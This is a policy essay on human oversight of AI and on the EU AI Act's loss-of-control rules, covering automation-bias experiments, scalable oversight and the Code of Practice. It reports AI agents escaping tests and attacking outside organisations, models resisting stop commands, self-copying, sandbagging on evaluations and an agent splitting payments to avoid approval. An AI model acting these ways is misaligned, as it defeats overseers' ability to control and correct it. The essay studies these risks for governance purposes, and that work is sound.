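Training overseers reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to the research Green reviewed. Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. The programmers who saw their results did much better in the next round, though practice may explain part of the improvement. An employer could also plant false outputs to keep overseers alert, much as the Spanish agency's "forced error" mode would during testing.

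A program could also show how uncertain it is, so that Marta reads the most uncertain cases first. This works if the program reports high uncertainty in the cases it gets wrong. But a program that has learned to mark down career gaps may reject a parent returning to work and report low uncertainty, so Marta would read other cases first and could miss the error.

Explanations have a similar limit. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Marta can quickly check a claim that an applicant has no driving licence, but not one that the applicant would fit in badly.

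Asking overseers to decide before they see the machine's advice has better support and would probably have helped the radiologists. But if Marta has to form her own view of all 3,600 rejected applicants, the program saves her employer very little.

More time would presumably help as well. In the coding experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

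An employer also cannot work out how many reviewers a program needs from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Adding a second overseer may help less than expected, because people tend to make less effort when they share a monitoring task. This is a problem for the AI Act's two-person rule on biometric matches, since each person knows the other is also checking.

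Auditing the overseers is the best response to the discrimination experiments. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing decisions to override a program for bias, and the Commission's EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Monthly figures could show that the supermarket chain rejects too many parents, regardless of whether the program or Marta is at fault. Applicants would then depend mainly on whoever reads the figures for protection, and much less on the person who approves each decision.

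### Institutional oversight

Green draws a more radical conclusion. Since oversight of single decisions is so unreliable, governments should assume that it does not work until someone proves otherwise, and should put more effort into deciding whether to use a program at all. Green calls this institutional oversight. It has two stages:

1. The agency justifies the program in writing. It has to show that the use crosses no "red line", that the decision does not depend too much on individual judgment, and that the program is trustworthy. If people are to oversee it, the agency also needs evidence that they can, preferably from experiments with the staff who would do the job.
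2. The public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the program without approval.

A trustworthy program could then handle decisions that need little discretion mostly by itself. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the program is untrustworthy. In the cases in between, people would normally decide, and they would use a program's help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

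This reopens the question of whether to delegate decisions to AI, which Article 14 mostly leaves out, and lets the public decide. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment resembles the first stage, but nobody has to approve the result. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the Act should at least require tests of human oversight.

Green's proposal would not guarantee good choices, since the Flint residents who pushed their city to stop using an effective pipe-finding tool were also exercising public control. The proposal covers only governments, so it would not reach Marta's employer. Laboratory tests may also overstate how well overseers perform, because overseers will be less alert after a year of correct outputs than in their first hour. Still, under the proposal people would make one decision carefully, with time and evidence, and they are probably better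 at that than at spotting the rare error among thousands of good decisions.

### Systems that know more than their overseers

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer or could measure the bias. When a system is more capable than any available expert, there may be nobody who knows the right answer. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways a weaker judge, such as a person, can supervise a stronger system.

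Recchia and colleagues tested a simple form of oversight with 192 people. Each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

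In 40 conversations, some people reached the right answer even though the model had started from the wrong one, either by getting it to contradict itself or by piecing the truth together from several replies. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers also helped when the model was wrong, but it did not help overall.

A person can therefore sometimes correct a model that has more knowledge. But this model was weak by 2026 standards, and a stronger one may produce fewer contradictions. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and found that its participants had probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

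Human overseers also have a growing amount of work to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI agents in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. People can follow ten steps, but they can hardly follow the thousands that an agent might take in a week.

These results are a strong reason not to rely on one person to check the outputs of a very capable system. They are weaker evidence about whether people could keep control of it. None of the systems was trying to deceive its overseer, and one that did would probably be harder to catch. But most participants worked alone and for a short time, whereas an AI company could use teams of experts, and other AI systems as monitors if it had good reason to trust them.

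Stopping a system also takes less knowledge than judging its outputs. Marta can switch off a program whose scores she cannot assess, if the switch works and she has a reason to use it. The experiments suggest that she often won't find that reason in time from the outputs alone.

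## Loss of control as a separate risk in the EU rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require the developer of a highly capable model to look for a reason to stop it before selling it, whereas Marta begins looking when the screening program is already scoring applicants. EU officials addressed loss of control mostly in these rules and very little in Article 14.

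### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It set strict requirements for programs that screen job applicants, but not for spam filters. A model that could do both jobs, and many others, did not clearly fit this scheme.

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how lawmakers came to include general-purpose AI in the Act. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested in November 2021 that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, and France took up the idea in 2022. Member states agreed on some duties late that year, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Parliament proposed a tiered set of rules in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December.

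Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which convened the Asilomar conference. The institute warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI, and Uuk helped to shape the later provisions. He therefore has an interest in presenting them as a success. Even so, his account connects the Asilomar organisers directly to EU law, through the chapter on models rather than the rules on human oversight. As Uuk describes it, the institute's warning concerned models that cut across the Act's high-risk categories. Someone could share that concern about gaps in the law without being concerned about loss of control.

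Recital 110 of the EU AI Act is better evidence of concern about control. It says that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which is close to the subject of Asilomar principle 22. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties by themselves.

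The quoted phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a month before the negotiators finished. The OECD traced its 2024 clause on decommissioning AI systems to discussions around the same summit. Concern about control thus entered both texts late, through a diplomatic meeting about advanced AI, and owed little to earlier European work on autonomy and oversight.

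### Which models the strictest rules cover

All providers of general-purpose models have to document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The rules on control apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition has three parts:

- The risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
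- It can spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

A job-screening program that marks down parents for a career gap can do serious harm, but the risk is not specific to advanced models because much simpler software could do the same. A model that could copy itself onto other companies' computers and keep running there would probably meet all three conditions.

As better models appear, an older one may no longer meet the first condition because it no longer matches the most advanced. It would still be just as able to resist a command to stop as before.

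A fixed threshold partly makes up for this. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that number in about 29 days. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

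Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes how a scientific panel can alert officials to models they have missed.

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four further duties:

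1. Evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

None of these duties requires a person to approve what the model does. The article does not mention loss of control, but the July 2025 Code of Practice does.

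### How the Code defines loss of control

The Code is a voluntary way for providers to show they comply with the Act. In its safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes they list include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI systems by themselves.

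In 2019 the EU's expert group mentioned superintelligence and similar subjects only in a footnote. Under the 2025 safety chapter, a company that signs must assess loss of control even if its managers think the risk is far-fetched.

The Code's definition best fits active loss of control, because every cause it lists is either something a model does or a way in which it was badly aligned. But a ministry's officials could gradually become unable to decide cases without software even if the model behaved perfectly throughout. The list is open-ended, so a provider could include this kind of dependence, but it would rarely know what had happened to the ministry's staff. Asilomar principle 16 fits this gradual dependence better than it fits active loss of control.

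The drafters also separated loss of control from the protection of individual rights. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the Code included infringements of fundamental rights among the core systemic risks. The third draft moved them to a second category, which providers assess only if they find such a risk in their own model. The drafters reasoned that companies building products on a model know more than the model's provider about how people will use it. This division makes sense for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on the product. It also means that officials dealing with a refused loan and officials dealing with a model that will not shut down may work from entirely different documents.

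### What a signatory has to assess, decide and report

Suppose a company has trained a model to do AI research, a use that Article 14 does not cover. The model works well in most tests, but in a few it continues its task after staff tell it to stop.

Under the safety chapter, the company must first write scenarios of what this could lead to, such as one in which copies of the model continue an experiment that the staff have cancelled. It must also test for relevant abilities, including evading human oversight and automating AI research, and for tendencies such as seeking power. Then it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A model may detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform, which Samwald and colleagues count as deception, so the company must leave a safety margin for tests that understate what the model can do.

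The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must have explained which levels it considers acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary keep the model off the market or withdraw it.

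This is a real choice about whether to go ahead, and it is broader in one way than the choice in principle 16 because it covers developing a model as well as using it. But the company both sets the acceptable level of risk and judges whether its model is below it, so a cautious company and a reckless one could get the same test results for the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The Code limits this mainly by requiring the company to justify its levels to the AI Office.

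Samwald and colleagues put the ability to shut down a model at the centre of their definition, yet surprisingly, none of their examples of safety measures is a way to do so. They list measures such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access to a few vetted users first. Since a provider must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it would presumably need a reliable way to halt the research model, but the Code leaves the provider to work out how.

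The security rules also address loss of control. They require protection against insiders, and the Code counts AI models as possible insiders, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A company therefore has to consider that its own model might try to copy itself out of secure storage.

Finally, the company must report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour directly instead of relying on the company's summary. Providers generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

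If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company has between two and 15 days to send a first report:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

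Every row describes a kind of damage or a breach of security. If the research model kept running for an hour after an order to stop and harmed nobody, no deadline would apply. The incident would probably count as a "near miss", which can oblige the company to update its report within a reasonable time. This seems too slow for a risk whose early signs may be harmless.

### Who signed the safety chapter

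The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The safety chapter affects fewer than 21 companies, because its duties are relevant only to the few that make the most advanced models. A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that such a provider has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta therefore has to deal with systemic risks, but it has not accepted the Code's list of those risks, so it could dispute whether loss of control is one of them.

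### Two kinds of protection

The rules for advanced models differ from Article 14 on almost every point:

| | Article 14 | Article 55 and the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | People whose health, safety or rights a particular system could harm | The public, against harm on a large scale |
| What is examined | A system's decisions and other outputs as it runs | A model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards |
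| When | During use | Before sale, and repeatedly during development and use |
| By whom | A person assigned by the organisation using the system | The provider, normally with independent evaluators; the AI Office can check |
| If the answer is bad | The overseer disregards or reverses the output, or halts the system | The provider adds safeguards, holds the model back or withdraws it; the Commission can order changes or removal, and can fine the provider |
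| Start of the duty | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

The same software can meet one set of rules and not the other. If Marta's program ran on an advanced model, the model's provider might show convincingly that people can always shut the model down, while the program kept rejecting parents. Or the program might treat every applicant fairly, although the underlying model had learned to behave well only when it detected a test.

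As the experiments on human overseers show, a team of specialists with weeks to examine one model is better placed to find problems than a recruiter with 3,600 rejections to read. But the specialists have to predict problems before they know what people will use the model for, and every product built on the model inherits any problem they miss.

### Enforcement after the incidents of 2026

The Commission had no power to enforce these duties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or remove a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In its press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers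 must address and mentioned recent public attention to "AI acting outside human control".

Security incidents involving AI models prompted that attention. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation and that the agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

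The developers temporarily lost control of these agents, which did unintended things outside the places where they were supposed to stay. A permanent loss would be much more dangerous, because the developer could not switch the agent off after discovering the problem, though the victims suffer the break-in either way. The European Commission itself used the term when it convened a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". The agenda also included recursive self-improvement, which had divided the expert group in 2018.

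At that meeting Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the first formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot leave. Virkkunen later said they also covered external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

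In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This political statement has no legal effect, and it combines ideas that EU law keeps in separate chapters. On 30 November the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

Bloomberg's sources said that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may follow in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, covering all the advanced models sold in Europe.

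### Whether the Act covers tests inside a company

The Commission may find that the incidents fall outside the Act, because Article 2 excludes testing before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, which *Recital 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Read plainly, these passages exempt a company testing an unreleased model, and some lawyers who commented on the cases in October doubted that the Act covers them.

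The exemption has a good purpose, since few people in Europe would do research on AI if every experiment in a university laboratory triggered the full set of duties. Lawmakers could also reasonably assume that a model could not hurt the public before its release, but the summer's incidents have undermined that assumption.

There are several ways to argue that the Act applies all the same, and they don't cover the same cases.

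The simplest argument is that one of the models had already been released. Arnold and Llerena describe only the more powerful of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time of the test, the exclusion for activity before release no longer applied to it. This argument would not work against a company whose escaped agent ran entirely on an unreleased model, and OpenAI's investigation found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role.

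Another argument is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and OpenAI's test involved Hugging Face's servers. But the Act uses this phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, such as trying out a screening program on actual applicants, and OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside. It would be strange if a company fell under the law only because its containment failed, though that is when people outside the company most need the law.

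A broader argument is that companies use unreleased models as well as test them, for example when a model spends months writing a company's software or running its experiments. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover such internal use, along with the objections to them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. This is probably the most important argument for loss of control, since a model that helps build its own successor may do so long before anyone can buy it. The argument fits the summer's incidents less clearly, because they happened during tests.

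The last argument concerns the risk assessment rather than the test. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise at any point in the model's lifecycle. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, whose drafters expected signatories to manage risks before as well as after release. But the Code takes its definitions from the Act, so if an unreleased research model is not a "general-purpose AI model", neither Article 55 nor the Code applies to it.

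Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but may not require companies to report future incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about it in any case. Officials would be in a much worse position if a company kept quiet about an escape from its laboratory and the victim never found out who was responsible.

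## What the change of meaning did to concern about losing control

By 2024, "human control" in official texts mostly meant the supervision of particular systems, and the EU dealt with loss of control in a separate set of rules. There are at least three ways to read this history:

- Displacement: officials took over the language of human control, narrowed it to decisions about persons, and so seemed to answer a concern they had left out.
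- Translation: the choice of whether to delegate survived in a more practical form, as human-in-command, the operator's right not to use a system, and the power to stop it.
- Separate ancestry: human oversight came from data protection, weapons law and engineering, so there was little to displace or translate.

Some scholars have defended parts of these readings, but nobody seems to have put forward any of them as a full account of what happened after Asilomar.

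### Displacement

Anyone who believes in displacement has to defend four claims:

1. Principle 16 expressed a concern about losing control of highly capable AI.
2. The drafters of later texts borrowed its language.
3. They used that language for a narrower purpose, mainly to protect individuals from automated decisions.
4. The familiar language led officials or the public to think that someone had dealt with the original concern.

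The usual objection to the first claim is that most of the concern about losing control was in other Asilomar principles, especially number 21 on catastrophic risks and number 22 on self-improving systems. If so, officials who borrowed only principle 16 omitted the warnings but did not change the principle's meaning. This is a good objection, though the organisers evidently thought principle 16 was also about very capable systems. When Conn introduced it to readers in 2017, one of the opening questions was how to keep control once AI "becomes much smarter than people".

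There is strong evidence that Floridi and colleagues borrowed from Asilomar, and fairly strong evidence that the European ethics group did. There is none for the OECD, so displacement could have occurred only in Europe, if at all.

Concern about losing control narrowed in EU texts between 2018 and 2019. In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies still mentioned AI that "allegedly builds AI better and faster than humans can", and systems that do things their designers did not foresee. A year later, the EU's expert group had reduced its discussion of these subjects to a short paragraph and a footnote. The narrowing was not complete, since the expert group's checklist still included a stop button.

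The case for displacement depends most on the claim that the language reassured people, which is also the claim with the weakest evidence. Koulu comes closest to making it. The 2019 expert guidelines warned that people might not adopt AI unless they could trust it, and Koulu saw human oversight as a source of that trust, which it could provide whether or not the overseer could do the job. People who trust a system because a human oversees it may well no longer ask whether anyone could stop it.

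Koulu asked whether worries about the existential dangers of "strong" AI were influencing policy on much simpler software. This suspicion is almost the opposite of the displacement reading, which holds that those worries had dropped out of the rules. The two views share only the claim that officials offered oversight in response to a fear it could not address.

The experts' open dispute also counts against the claim that the language of oversight displaced concern about losing control. They published a passage on self-improving AI, labelled it highly controversial and then shortened it, so they had not forgotten the subject. The lawmakers who added rules for general-purpose models in 2023 were not satisfied with the language of oversight either. The best evidence for displacement would be a case in which an official rejected a proposal on loss of control because human oversight already covered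 it, but no such case is known.

The claim that human oversight displaced concern about losing control is harder to dismiss in a weaker form. Even if work on oversight never misled anyone, it may have taken up time that officials could have spent on the problem of systems nobody can stop.

### Translation

On the translation reading, the change made principle 16 more practical, as it needed to be. An overseer under Article 14 can decline to use a system, just as a manager in command can. Drafters also added powers to override and stop a system, which principle 16 lacks. Together, these powers seem to cover directing, correcting and stopping AI.

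One objection is that these powers belong to individual operators. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It stresses that control is always relative to someone, so one group can be in control while another has lost it. For example, a supermarket chain that can switch off its screening program at any time controls its hiring, but if every employer in a town uses the same program, job applicants there may have very little control over whether they find work.

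Their account also helps to locate what the translation left out. They hold that people stay in control only if they can do four things:

- set goals and change them later;
- run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- respond with enough speed and force to whatever gets in the way;
- keep the goals of the different parts of a system aligned.

Article 14 covers human involvement in a system's operation quite well, since the overseer must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and intervene. But it gives the overseer almost no say over the system's goals. Principle 16 addresses goals more strongly, because it requires that AI systems serve "human-chosen objectives".

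Another objection, made in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), is that Article 14's powers to override and stop a system assume that people can understand and halt it, which is hard to achieve with AI agents. As a general example of how unpredictably agents can fail, the paper describes an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and told staff it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

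Someone at the newspaper could presumably have switched the agent off, but that would not have brought the PlayStation back. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an emergency switch triggered by certain events works only if its designers can foresee those events. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions no such state exists. They also note that the Act requires the provider to design oversight measures but does not clearly oblige the organisation using the system to implement them.

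These are serious problems with how well the translation works, but a law can preserve an idea and still be too weak to achieve it. The loss of the collective "humans" is more damaging to the translation reading, because a power that only operators hold is different from one that humans hold collectively.

### Separate ancestry

Some precedents for human oversight are older than the Asilomar principle, which supports the view that the two have separate origins. EU law has restricted automated decisions about individuals since 1995, and the debate on meaningful human control of weapons began before the Asilomar conference. Koulu traces the engineering term "human-in-the-loop" back further, to research on aviation safety after the Second World War. A 1951 report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed 11 statements about which tasks suit people and which suit machines. It described people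 as better at judgment and improvisation, and machines as better at speed and computation. Koulu thinks EU policy still relies on this division, although later research on how people and machines work together has moved beyond it.

If the idea of human oversight came from these sources, its drafters did not need the Asilomar principle. In that case, the idea never included the concern about highly capable AI, so the drafters did not drop it.

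The European ethics group's 2018 phrase about delegating decisions nearly repeats Asilomar principle 16, and AI4People quoted the principle in full that same year. This wording is the main objection to the claim that the European texts developed independently of Asilomar. It shows that the claim is wrong about the texts on autonomy, though it may be right about Article 22 of the GDPR and much of Article 14 of the AI Act.

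The conclusion also doesn't follow from the dates. Engineers wanted a human in the loop partly because a machine might do something its operator could not correct in time, and campaigners feared weapons that would select their own targets. Both groups were worried about losing control of machines, though simpler ones. That worry could have reached AI policy through an idea from those fields, without any influence from Asilomar.

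In engineering, too, human control served more than technical purposes. American officials in the Apollo programme wanted astronauts visibly in command, in contrast to a Soviet programme they considered over-automated. Human control was reassuring the public long before anyone wrote AI principles, which gives the displacement reading some unexpected support.

### Five cases

The readings differ most clearly when applied to particular cases. The table shows which text covers each case and what it requires.

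| Case | Text that applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A refused loan | Article 22 of the GDPR; Article 14 of the AI Act from December 2027 | A valid exception to the ban on automated decisions, with safeguards such as human review; a scoring system that people can effectively oversee |
| An agent taking thousands of steps | Article 14, if the use is high-risk | People who can monitor, override and halt the agent |
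| Delegation that builds up across society | No binding text; UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest | That humans decide whether to cede control, and only in limited contexts |
| A system that does not stop when told | Article 14, if the use is high-risk; Article 55, if the model is among the most advanced; OECD principle 1.4 | A stop procedure; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; mechanisms to override, repair or decommission |
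| A model used inside its developer before release | Article 55, if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | Risk assessment, security and incident reports |

Two rules with different aims protect Anna, whose bank's program refused her a loan. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system effectively. A skilled team that monitors the program and steps in when refusals look wrong may protect her better than a clerk who clicks through every file. But of the two rules, only Article 22 lets Anna demand that someone look at her case.

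Separate origins best explain this case. European lawmakers were protecting people like Anna long before 2017 and did not need principle 16 to do so.

Suppose an agent that recruits staff takes 5,000 steps in a week. A person who spent 20 seconds checking each step would need almost 28 hours and would understand very little. The law does not require such checks. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override, not that a human be present.

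That ability is of little use if the overseer learns of a bad step too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that approval becomes a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to study it, and the power to change what happens. It suggests limiting what an agent may do without permission, so that people can concentrate on the decisions that matter. The employer might let the agent sort applications freely but require approval before it makes an offer or spends money. If 40 of the 5,000 steps need approval and each takes ten minutes, the overseer needs less than seven hours a week.

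*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that only reacting to an agent's behaviour will eventually be insufficient, and that "effectively" in Article 14 may therefore require oversight to start earlier, when people specify what the agent is to do. If courts accept this, part of principle 16 will return to the law, because deciding beforehand what an agent may do alone is a choice about "how" to delegate.

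This is the best case for translation, but it has two weaknesses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that Article 14 requires the kind of oversight to vary with the situation, and that no existing infrastructure for running agents can enforce this. It also warns that language models learn from texts with many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, so an agent might do the same even when its instructions forbid it. The agent could, for example, split a large payment into several small ones that need no approval.

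Until Article 14 applies, the buyer must rely mostly on the contract with the seller to make sure a human really can take over. New EU product liability rules, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, will make it easier to prove a product was defective, but they help only after the product has caused harm.

Delegation can build up across society until a country can no longer stop using a type of AI system, even though each operator can still switch off its own. For example, every hospital in a country might buy a program that reads scans and comply fully with Article 14. Any one hospital could switch its program off and borrow radiologists from its neighbours. But after twenty years in which hospitals trained few new radiologists, they could not all switch their programs off at once.

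The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes this kind of loss, in which AI takes over the work that kept its overseers competent. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and that systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause this.

None of the official texts deals with this properly. Public hospitals must assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but each assessment covers one hospital's use, not the country's supply of radiologists. UNESCO's principle that humans decide whether to cede control comes closer, but it is not binding and does not specify which body decides. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring how much influence people have lost, so that a government would at least know when to act.

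The change of meaning most plausibly displaced concern about losing control where that concern was about society as a whole. Asilomar Principle 16 can mean that humanity should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, but the later texts gave that choice mostly to users and operators. They might have left out society's choice even without misleading language, because laws about products and personal data are poorly suited to changes in a whole society.

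Several texts apply to a system that does not stop when told, but none explains how to make it stop. Gardhouse and colleagues expect that companies building products on a model will lack the information they need for effective oversight, because the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough.

Which cases count as loss of control depends on the definition. Suppose a model keeps working for an hour after an order to stop, then halts. The Code's definition plausibly covers this risk, because the people in charge could not reliably shut the model down. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a stricter definition, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". By that definition, the delay was only a warning. The Code's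 broader definition suits regulators better, because by the time a case meets the stricter one, they may be unable to do anything about it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that some definitions of loss of control refer to control and others to oversight. One, from the research organisation RAND, describes situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI. "Oversight" can therefore mean both what a recruiter does with a screening program and what would have to fail for a catastrophe to occur. This double meaning makes the central mistake of the displacement reading easier to make today than in 2019. For example, a company could point to its compliance with Article 14, and a careless reader could take this as evidence that the company can stop its most capable model.

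The EU's rules avoid that mistake because they treat loss of control as a separate risk. Their legal requirements capture the concern fairly well, but how to comply with them is poorly understood.

**A model used inside its developer before release.** Companies often use their best models themselves before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Whether the AI Act covers such use is an open question, according to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, who thinks the most persuasive argument runs as follows:

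1. To be useful inside a company, a model usually has to become part of a larger system with tools and permissions.
2. The Act treats a system as "put into service" when a provider supplies it for its own use in the EU.
3. A recital states that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The rules for general-purpose models then apply, even though no customer can buy the model.

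On this argument, a Californian company that gives its engineers in Dublin an unreleased model to write code for the model's successor would already have to assess the risk of losing control of the unreleased model. The argument is weaker if only staff in California use the model, though the Act might still apply to the system if staff in the EU use its output.

The same recital contains the best counterargument, because it exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. A model that helps to build the company's next product seems essential to that product, but the company could reply that customers who buy the product will never use the model.

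The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, as covering work such as training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study it. The exemption is sensible for small experiments but more worrying for a highly capable model, since that model would have been trained to misbehave.

California's law on advanced AI avoids most of this uncertainty by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. This is also the only one of the five cases in which the 2017 Asilomar principles are clearer than the AI Act, though they are not enforceable. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on self-improving systems, whether or not they are released.

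### Why the meaning shifted

Four explanations for the shift are plausible, and each accounts for a different part of it.

Existing rights law best explains what the 2019 guidelines contained. The experts could build on the EU's Charter and on Article 22 of the GDPR, which already connected automated decisions with human intervention. They had no comparable law on machines that resist their operators, but they could still have addressed that problem.

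Bias took priority because its harms were already visible. Koulu describes how algorithmic bias became the leading concern after the news outlet ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it was biased against minorities. A regulator could examine real defendants and their scores, but nobody could examine a superintelligent machine. This is a good reason to deal with bias first, but it does not explain why the experts also cut the account of how a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values.

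Disagreement about future AI is the best explanation for that cut, since the experts themselves recorded the dispute. The organisers at Asilomar also faced disagreement, but they needed only wording that most participants could accept for their own reasons. The expert group was writing practical guidance with a checklist, and it is hard to write a checklist for a danger when members disagree about whether it exists.

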